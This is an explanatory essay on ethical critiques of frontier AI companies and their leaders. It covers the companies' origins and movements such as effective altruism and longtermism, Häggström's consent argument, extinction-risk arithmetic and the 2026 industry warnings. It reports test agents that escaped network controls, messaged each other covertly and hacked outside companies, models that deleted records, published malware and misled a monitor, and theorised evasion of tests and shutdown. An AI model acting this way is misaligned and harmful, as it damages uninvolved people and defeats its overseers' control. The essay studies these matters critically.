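# Critiques of the ethics of frontier AI companies and their leaders

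## The companies, their leaders and the movements around them

Frontier AI companies train models that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta draw most of the ethical criticism aimed at the industry. Several of their leaders talk openly about building superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some of these leaders have also warned that such a system could cause human extinction. Critics object to the aim, to the companies' conduct in pursuing it, and to a moral outlook that critics think most people do not share. The usual defence is that someone will build this technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to build it.

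### How the companies began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the first of these companies, in London in 2010 to build general AI, a system that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Few academics took the idea seriously at the time. The founders meant to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems, from disease to energy, for the benefit of humanity. Legg also feared AI, and in 2011 he ranked it as the greatest risk of this century, just ahead of engineered pathogens. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, merged it with its other big AI laboratory in 2023, and made Hassabis chief executive of the combined Google DeepMind.

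That purchase worried people who did not want Google to own the technology alone. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI regardless, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. By December the two were co-chairs of OpenAI, a new nonprofit. Its founders wrote that the world would need a leading laboratory able to "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 that arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Altman is its chief executive. The board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back five days later. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, took charge of the ChatGPT business in July 2026,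 according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026).

Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic in January 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after they left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. He is chief executive and she is president. Anthropic put more weight than OpenAI on alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. It too is a public benefit corporation, and in November 2026 it held the largest public share offering ever.

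Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. He later complained that it had turned from an open nonprofit into a closed business tied to Microsoft, and that it trained its models to be politically correct at the expense of the truth. In 2023 he founded xAI, promising a truth-seeking alternative. The company merged with his rocket maker, SpaceX, in February 2026. Five months later it took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), though much of the press still calls it xAI.

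Mark Zuckerberg built Meta on social media, without a founding story of this kind, and set up Meta Superintelligence Labs only in 2025, with Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. The two men's stated aim, in the podcast interview *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), is to put superintelligence in the hands of billions of people. Meta has bet heavily on this, and *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reported that its finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

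OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each exist partly because their founders did not trust whoever was building AI before them. Altman's message to Musk already contains what people now call the race argument, the defence that a careful company should build dangerous AI because less careful ones otherwise would. The founders' distrust may well have been sincere, and sometimes it looks justified. But each time they responded by adding another company to the race, with its own investors to satisfy. Much of the argument about Anthropic in particular depends on a question of fact, which is whether a careful newcomer makes the whole field safer or just speeds it up.

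### The movements

Many people at these companies belong to, or have spent time around, a few small intellectual movements. These movements make different claims, so an objection to one may not apply to another at all, but they share members and outsiders tend to treat them as one.

Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. A donor planning to give $5,000 to the local museum might first work out how many children the same money would protect from malaria if spent on bed nets. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Many members of the movement later turned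 to AI. Forlini describes adherents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who believe AI could do enormous good but has a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone finds a way to make it reliably follow human instructions and values. The movement also includes investors in the industry, and Trump administration officials now attack it by name.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill, who made the case for a general audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), rests it on three premises. The first is that future people count. He asks the reader to imagine leaving broken glass on a hiking trail. If a child will cut herself on it, it hardly matters whether she does so next week or in a hundred years. The second is that there could be a lot of future people, because humanity might last a very long time. The third is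 that we can make their lives better, which means that people alive now can change how the future goes and can tell roughly in which direction.

Each premise sounds modest, and most of the argument's force comes from multiplying them. If ten trillion people could live after us, and a programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, then the programme is worth ten million future lives in expectation, ten times as many as a programme certain to save a million people today. These figures are invented, but the argument does take this form. The calculation counts people who would never exist if humanity died out, and it treats their absence as a loss. MacAskill's three premises do not establish that, and he argues separately that failing to bring people into existence is a moral loss if their lives would be good enough.

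The premise about influence is most open to attack, because nobody has a record of steering the world over thousands of years. Longtermists reply that some events have permanent effects. Extinction is the obvious example because it can't be reversed, and a person who helps prevent it doesn't need to forecast the year 5000 in detail. That seems right for extinction but less so for projects such as spreading better values. Another worry is that the arithmetic lets a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweigh any certain good. Some longtermists accept this. Others say that the risks they care about are not tiny, and compare precautions against them to wearing a seatbelt.

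People often confuse longtermism with effective altruism. Effective altruism is concerned with the question of how to do the most good, and longtermism is one answer. An effective altruist who gives everything to malaria charities because the evidence there is better is not a longtermist. A longtermist also doesn't have to be an effective altruist, or even think in terms of adding up benefits. Ord, for example, suggests that we owe something to our descendants because earlier generations worked and made sacrifices for us. MacAskill also separates longtermism, on which the long-run future is one key moral priority among others, from a stronger version on which it is *the* key priority. Much of the alarm about longtermism concerns the strong version. Loose definitions add to the confusion. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, a guide to the quarrels among people who worry about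 AI, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) define longtermism as roughly the view that a person in the far future deserves the same moral weight as a person today. But that is only its first premise, and plenty of people could accept it while doubting that anyone can do much about the far future.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed fifty million people would not qualify if humanity recovered. Bristow and colleagues note that researchers on present-day harms often use the word more broadly, for whatever threatens the existence of a particular person or community, so two people arguing about "existential" harm from AI may mean different things. People can also worry about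 extinction without accepting longtermism, since it would kill more than eight billion living people. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and presumably very few of them based that view on the trillions of people who might live in the future.

Total utilitarianism goes further, holding that the right act produces the greatest sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. A world of ten billion people who each enjoy 8 units of wellbeing has a total of 80 billion, while a crowded world of a hundred billion people with 1 unit each has a total of 100 billion. A total utilitarian has to prefer the crowded world even though everybody in it is worse off. The sum includes animals, and would include machines if they could feel. Many longtermists find the view attractive because it counts every additional happy life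 as a gain, which makes a large future enormously valuable. But longtermism does not depend on total utilitarianism, so finding the crowded world absurd does not refute MacAskill.

The rationalist community grew up around blogs, above all LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. Its members share habits of thought more than a doctrine. They try to correct their own biases and to reason with explicit probabilities. A rationalist might put the chance that a friend's start-up survives the year at 30%, then lower it to 15% on hearing that the main customer has left. The same habit produces "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Critics with a wide range of views call such numbers subjective and unscientific. Yudkowsky has spent much of his life warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, yet Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many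 people interested in general AI, had helped DeepMind find funding, and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is named as a play on effective altruism but takes nearly the opposite position on AI. Its supporters want AI developed as fast as possible and generally consider the existential risk from it negligible. An accelerationist would vote against a bill requiring companies to prove a model safe before release, arguing that every month of delay postpones cures and that competition between many AI systems protects people better than a regulator does. The movement emerged in 2022 in a newsletter by pseudonymous authors, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, and investors such as Marc Andreessen adopted the label.

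Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two prominent critics, treat several of these movements as one family, under the acronym TESCREAL. Personal connections are easier to establish than how much any of these ideas guide what the companies do. Bristow and colleagues point out that even these critics are uncertain how far AI developers endorse the ideas.

### Four different charges

Critics of the companies make at least four accusations, often together. It helps to consider them separately, because the evidence that settles one may not bear on another.

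One critique is that the goal itself is wrong. On this view, nobody should build superintelligence, or at least not yet, because the risk is too great or because it would create a bad world. Even a perfectly honest company with contented staff would be doing wrong, so its good behaviour is no defence. A defender has to show that the danger is smaller than critics think or that the benefits are large enough to justify it, or else fall back on the race argument.

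Complaints about conduct are more ordinary. They concern broken promises, books taken without permission, underpaid workers and harm to users, and they would apply even if the company didn't make AI. They are also the easiest to check, because people can read the contracts, court records and companies' earlier statements.

Critics also suspect that talk of safety or of benefiting humanity hides a wish for money or power, or an ideology the speaker would rather not advertise. Bristow and colleagues describe how warnings of extinction can benefit AI companies. The warnings make a product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. They put a few executives at the centre of the debate on regulation, and can lead to regulatory capture, in which the rules end up serving the established firms they should restrain. They also draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. This shows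 that companies gain from the warnings, but not whether they believe them or whether the warnings are true. Better evidence of motive comes from whether people act on their words when doing so is against their interests. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models, having registered xAI as a company earlier that month.

The last criticism is that even with a good goal, clean conduct and pure motives, these people have no right to decide for everyone else. Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of Meta's votes, told Cheeky Pint about preparing to spend one or two hundred billion dollars on AI before having seen the models it was meant to produce. Meta's shareholders at least chose to invest, unlike the people who would have to live with a superintelligence. Critics extend the point to the movements around the companies. Forlini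 reports a 2024 survey in which effective altruists were 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32. Those figures describe a movement rather than any company's management, and a more representative group would have no better mandate to make such decisions for everyone. A defender can rightly say that inventors have never asked for the public's permission, though few earlier inventors said their invention might kill the public.

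A critic can strongly support one of these charges and reject another. An accelerationist may accuse Anthropic of asking for regulation to shut out rivals, which is a charge about motives, and still want superintelligence sooner. A researcher who thinks the goal is monstrous may believe that the people pursuing it are entirely sincere, and find them more frightening because of that.

The Future of Life Institute letter that Musk signed exposed the deepest split. It called for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and gathered more than 30,000 signatures. According to Bristow and colleagues, some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who were also trying to limit AI's harm to society. They objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms the industry was already causing. Many of them thought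 the power that the signatories feared was exaggerated, and saw the fear as free advertising.

Bristow and colleagues argue that the quarrel rests on a disagreement about how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control. Some expect it if development continues; others put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. The sceptics' case has weakened since 2024, when they could dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect". That is hard to do now that AI models have helped settle problems like the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics can still doubt that AI will escape human control, since a system can be brilliant at mathematics without doing so. But that doubt also became harder to sustain in mid-2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained internet access that nobody had meant to give them and broke into outside systems. None of this weakens the same sceptics'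 criticisms about bias, pay or copyright, which never depended on AI being weak. Despite their quarrel, Bristow and colleagues find, both groups support many of the same rules and think technology firms usually do not take ethics seriously.

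## The GPT-5 release and the charge of risking everyone's life without consent

Olle Häggström's essay *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) combines the complaint that nobody should build superintelligence with the complaint that nobody gave these companies permission. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues that companies act impermissibly when they build ever more powerful AI without any meaningful guarantee that it won't one day kill everyone. He dated the essay 6 August, the day before OpenAI released GPT-5, and his main example is the decision to release that model.

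### The taxi and the bomb

Häggström's essay opens with a passenger and two close relatives in a taxi as the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares Altman to the driver because releasing GPT-5 would give many millions of people a useful product, at some risk that the AI would be both able and inclined to take control of the world.

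Häggström names three differences between the cases and thinks each makes Altman's position worse. Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe from a new model, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask for consent.

The comparison of stakes is less one-sided than that, because a model's benefits also reach far more people than a taxi ride's do. In the taxi, a 1% chance of losing four lives, with perhaps forty years left in each, is an expected loss of about 1.6 years of life to save twenty minutes in total. Suppose a new model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone and saved 500 million users an hour each. The expected loss would be 320,000 years of life, against about 57,000 years of time saved. The loss would still outweigh the benefit, but saving six hours per user would reverse that. At a 1% risk, each user would have to save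 more than six years. So the taxi analogy is a good guide only if the probability is much nearer to the driver's 1% than to one in a million.

Häggström's case that a chatbot's successors carry such a risk has three premises. The first is that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to seize power. The second, which Häggström regards as the most debatable, is that people may do this fairly soon. The third is that unless people make the machine's goals match human ones, it may develop different goals and put them ahead of human welfare. It wouldn't need to hate anyone to do this, since staying switched on and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal.

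Häggström finds one precedent for gambling with the whole planet. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, might start a chain reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller judged this very unlikely in a report, but ended by noting "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and called further work highly desirable. Häggström sees a similar caveat in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 from March 2023. OpenAI judged the model "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that the risks needed further research, but released it anyway.

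Häggström's account differs slightly from the history. Konopinski and his colleagues wrote their report in August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so it can't show exactly what the physicists knew when they went ahead, though they had made earlier calculations. The report's conclusion was also stronger than its last sentence suggests. According to the abstract, which appears in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, the air would always lose more energy through radiation than the reactions could supply. The physicists reached that result even though they deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were unsure.

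If anything, this makes the AI case look worse. The physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost, and nobody has a comparable equation for an AI takeover. Even predictions based on good physics were sometimes wrong. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls the Castle Bravo test of 1954, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

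### What insiders think the risk is

Häggström rejects the excuse that the leaders may not know about the danger. In interviews in 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In a podcast interview the same year, Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25%, according to Häggström. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed an open letter on extinction risk from AI.

More recently, in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed a colleague who had resigned in protest, confirming that the fear of extinction inside the company is sincere. He put the risk at more than 10% over the next ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. His estimate did not refer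 to existing models, whose risk he called "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026).

Others in the field share Hubinger's concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes another Anthropic team leader, Samuel Marks, who said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". She also cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

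These numbers cover different things, and none of them is an estimate for GPT-5. Hubinger's covers ten years of AI development by everybody. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over a hundred major releases, each would carry about 0.1%, or some eight million expected deaths. But later, more capable models would presumably carry most of the risk, and GPT-5's share may have been tiny. The estimates therefore count much more against the whole programme of building superintelligence than against the release that Häggström chose.

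### How much risk is acceptable

Nobody can demand zero risk, because even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. Häggström points to the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo that led to the First World War. If GPT-5 had one chance in 10³⁰ of ending civilisation, he would dismiss the risk. But a one-in-a-million chance, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product.

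Even so, he won't call such a risk forbidden based on that calculation, because it has the same problem with tiny chances of vast outcomes as longtermist calculations do. If multiplying an outcome's probability by its size were always a sound guide, anyone could dictate other people's behaviour by describing a bad enough outcome, however far-fetched.

Counting future generations would make the expected death toll far higher. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, so a one-in-a-million risk would mean an expected loss of ten billion lives. Häggström has some sympathy for longtermism but considers it "an impractical detour" here, since AI might kill people who are alive now. He is right that the argument can do without it, because a 10% risk already means an expected 800 million deaths among people living today. The objection doesn't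 need utilitarian arithmetic either. The taxi passenger refuses because it's outrageous to risk other people's lives to save five minutes. Plenty of people far from longtermist circles see it this way. Current Affairs, for example, ran an article titled *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He admitted that his own "might be as high as 0.02". Häggström treats this as the extinction risk below which Aaronson would let AI development continue, but Aaronson's definition was limited to risk accepted in exchange for knowledge, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or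 the true theory of quantum gravity.

Some readers took Aaronson's 2% for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had never offered it as one, but then also gave about 2% as his probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. He may be less relaxed now. In a later post on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he wrote that, having failed to see as far ahead as others had, the least he could do was "update".

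Someone who is comfortable with 2% still has to say what it is 2% of. Häggström warns against applying the figure separately to each new model from each company. If every release carries a 2% risk, the chance that at least one of *n* releases ends in catastrophe is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This comes to 18% after ten releases, just under 50% after 34, and 50.7% after 35. To keep the total to 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

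The formula treats releases as independent, so the next one still carries a 2% risk even after everyone has survived all the earlier ones. This assumption could make the total too high or too low. Suppose there is a 50% chance that models of this kind are harmless, and that otherwise each release carries a 4% risk. The first release still carries a 2% risk, but the total after 35 is 38% instead of 51%, and it can never pass 50%. Each uneventful release is also some evidence that the models are harmless. But successive models differ, and if more capable ones are more dangerous, surviving the weaker ones is little evidence about the stronger ones, and the total rises faster than the formula implies.

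### Whose consent?

Doctors may not try a dangerous drug on a patient who hasn't agreed to it, but Häggström admits that this rule doesn't extend so simply to Altman trying GPT-5 on humanity. He takes up a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, nobody can ever build a railway or a power grid, because somebody will always object. Without a veto, some people will bear the risk with no right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent. Hansson also objects that asking for consent gives the public a finished proposal to accept or refuse, when they should be helping to work out the alternatives.

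People who sign up for ChatGPT can accept a product's risks for themselves, but they can't consent for a farmer who has never been online and is exposed to the same risk of extinction. Hansson's dilemma still gives OpenAI a partial defence, because almost every large project lacks the individual consent of everyone it affects. That lack can't by itself make AI special, but the amount of risk that the industry's own leaders describe is unusual.

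Häggström instead considers democratic consent, which he thinks the companies would need even if all went well, because their plans would overturn the labour market and much else. That consent would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood the subject, and he sees neither.

Democracies sometimes ask for collective consent to a dangerous project. Swedish law, for example, lets a municipality veto a repository for spent nuclear fuel on its territory. For superintelligence, the whole world would have to consent. Most of the leading companies are American, but even a well-informed American election would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. Häggström wants the United States to regulate first, with binding international agreements soon after.

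A defender can answer that elected governments were free to stop GPT-5 and didn't, but inaction is weak evidence of consent when few voters knew there was anything to decide. Häggström also cites polls suggesting that a silent majority in the West wants to slow down. Aaronson asks what right anyone would have to take generative AI away now that the world has tried it. That is a fair question about the chatbots people already use, but a weaker objection to stopping future systems, which nobody relies on yet.

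### Tests that reached outsiders

The day of a model's release may be too late to ask for anyone's permission. Companies test new models for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström thinks these tests would fail with a truly dangerous one. No finite set of tests covers everything that users will try. A model that can detect it is being tested could hide its abilities, so the results are only as trustworthy as the model. Testing also requires running the model, which already exposes staff to it, and a sufficiently persuasive model might win them over.

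This last worry was hypothetical in 2025, but in July 2026 models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how it happened. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The worst behavior came from a research model for internal use only. Its agents, meaning copies of the model working on separate tasks, got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They found ways to leave each other messages and began to divide up the work. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test, but none of this improved their scores. No OpenAI model had ever solved nearly any of the tasks they discussed. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking an outside company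 was "arguably unauthorized", and weighed this against the goal of finding a solution.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of this, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models four days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face did not know until then who had attacked it. Its staff had first tried to defend themselves with a leading American laboratory's model, but that model's restrictions on hacking got in the way, while the attacking models' safeguards had been turned down. The staff then switched to an open-source Chinese model.

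Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reported similar incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it later found a fourth. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one to get into a security company's database.

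Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures, since the models had kept saying that they were in a simulation. It retracted this in September because the models had explained away plenty of evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly continued. The company conceded that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. When Anthropic ran one kind of automated monitor over the records, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. This is very close to what Häggström feared, except that the model misled an automated monitor instead of a human tester.

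OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world, while Anthropic stressed the limits of its own incidents. Anthropic said its models never coordinated with each other, hid their actions or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task, and it believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation does not cover cases where a model is given internet access on purpose. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged a separate case in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 such access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

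The harm in these incidents is comparable to burglary and vandalism, far short of extinction, and it can't establish that a figure like 10% is right. It does confirm Häggström's narrower claim that testing can harm people who never agreed to take part. But a company that skipped the tests would release its models without knowing what they might do, so the incidents are a reason for better isolation more than for less testing. Häggström argues that the companies shouldn't be building the models at all.

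### The benefits, the doubts and the outcome

A driver who jumps the bridge to get a dying passenger to hospital has a better excuse than one who wants to save five minutes. Defenders of AI believe they are in the first driver's position, because AI might cure diseases and protect humanity from other dangers. Aaronson thought the chance of existential catastrophe this century was well above 2% even before AI, from causes such as nuclear war and climate change.

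This defence works only if AI would remove more risk than it adds. Suppose other dangers carry a 5% chance of extinction this century and AI would halve it. If AI adds a 2% risk of its own, building it lowers the total from 5% to about 4.5%, and the gamble makes sense. If AI adds 10%, the total rises to about 12%. Even if AI eliminated every other danger, a 10% risk would be worth taking only if those dangers together came to more than 10%. So the leaders who give the highest estimates of AI risk have the most trouble using this defence.

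The argument from medicine leads to a similar result. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Even on the far too generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, should therefore want to wait. If the risk is 2%, the year would need to remove more than a third of it. (One company's delay may not reduce the risk at all if its rivals carry on, which is the race argument again.) None of this settles the question of consent, since a patient with months to live may want to take a gamble that a healthy twenty-year-old would refuse.

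Another reply is that all these probabilities are guesswork. Aaronson said that his own estimate might rest on "made-up numbers". Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is probably below 3%, with a best estimate of 1.6%. But 1.6% of eight billion people is still 128 million. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. Critics could fairly say that this amounts to a ban, because nobody knows how to show it. Doubt about the probabilities does help an executive who sincerely believes that AI won't kill anyone, because such a person may be badly wrong but isn't knowingly gambling with other people's lives. Amodei and Hubinger can't claim this defence, given their own estimates.

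OpenAI did release GPT-5, and no catastrophe followed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* judged it among the best models in most respects but not a great leap over its rivals. Albergotti (2025), in *Why AI can’t be trusted for mission-critical work yet*, reported that the Future of Life Institute called the launch "a dangerous step" towards superintelligence. That complaint is more about where OpenAI was heading than about this model.

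GPT-5's safe release doesn't show that the risk was acceptable, just as a driver who lands a reckless jump was still wrong to try it. It is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. Someone who began evenly split between "no risk" and "a 2% risk of catastrophe per release" should still put 49.5% on the second view after one safe release, and about a third after 35. GPT-5 was probably too weak to do what Häggström feared, but he objects that OpenAI had no reliable way of knowing this beforehand. Anthropic's admission a year later about its own checks suggests that his objection was reasonable.

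## The extinction warnings of 2026 and the charge that they are a sales pitch

Two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

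Many commentators took the extinction warnings of autumn 2026 for advertising. People had accused AI companies of this for years, but these warnings came with proposals, which makes the accusation easier to test.

### What the leaders proposed

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check its practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone, and has since let evaluators in.

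Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing AI development without halting it. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Amodei still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

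Altman gave similar warnings. He told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, and Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* reported that he warned in early November against surrendering decisions to advanced systems. On 30 November he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on a limit to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and loosen it as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to companies that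 broke the rules.

Such limits need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which is a score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each word that actually comes next in a text of *N* words, then

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing at random among eight words. Lower scores are better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

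Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days after Altman and Brockman. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate, but doubted that loss could serve as a limit by itself. Loss captures only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model with more reinforcement learning, so the rule would push everyone towards training it doesn't measure.

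### An advertisement

Warnings of extinction make a product sound powerful. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls this "criti-hype", a word coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour accepts that Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the alarm in September, believe what they say. He objects that the fear helps the business by supplying the race argument.

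In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its trucks may burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. The comparison works well against the race argument. But Ford would lose customers, because a truck's tendency to catch fire has nothing to do with what makes it useful. An AI system that can break into a company's network can probably also repair its software, so the frightening skill is close to the one for sale. An extinction warning can therefore double as a sales pitch, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*.

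The academic version of this charge is "deep hype", a term Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) introduced in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype fades quickly because the product soon arrives or disappoints, but deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so it is almost impossible to check and can attract money for years. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty around general AI, including what it is, when it will come and whether humanity will survive it, and argues that venture capital thrives on them. Investors who say they are protecting humanity's future can present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty.

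This describes the incentives well, but it can't separate hype from foresight, since a true warning about a distant danger would also be hard to verify today. Some of the industry's shorter-term predictions can already be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months' time generally took six to eighteen. Those forecasts were about capabilities, so their accuracy doesn't show that the leaders are right about extinction. Still, anyone will be able to check Amodei's botnet warning when its deadline arrives, between March and September 2027.

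Seymour also objects on technical grounds that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so the theory that it might scheme to avoid being switched off mistakes a way of describing its behaviour for a cause. He may be right, but a thermostat still heats the house, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did damage whether or not they had anything that deserves to be called a goal.

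### A distraction

Other critics worry less about whether the warnings are a sales pitch than about where they direct attention. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe to see the havoc AI is causing. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argues that talk of apocalypse misdirects both opposition to the industry and its regulation.

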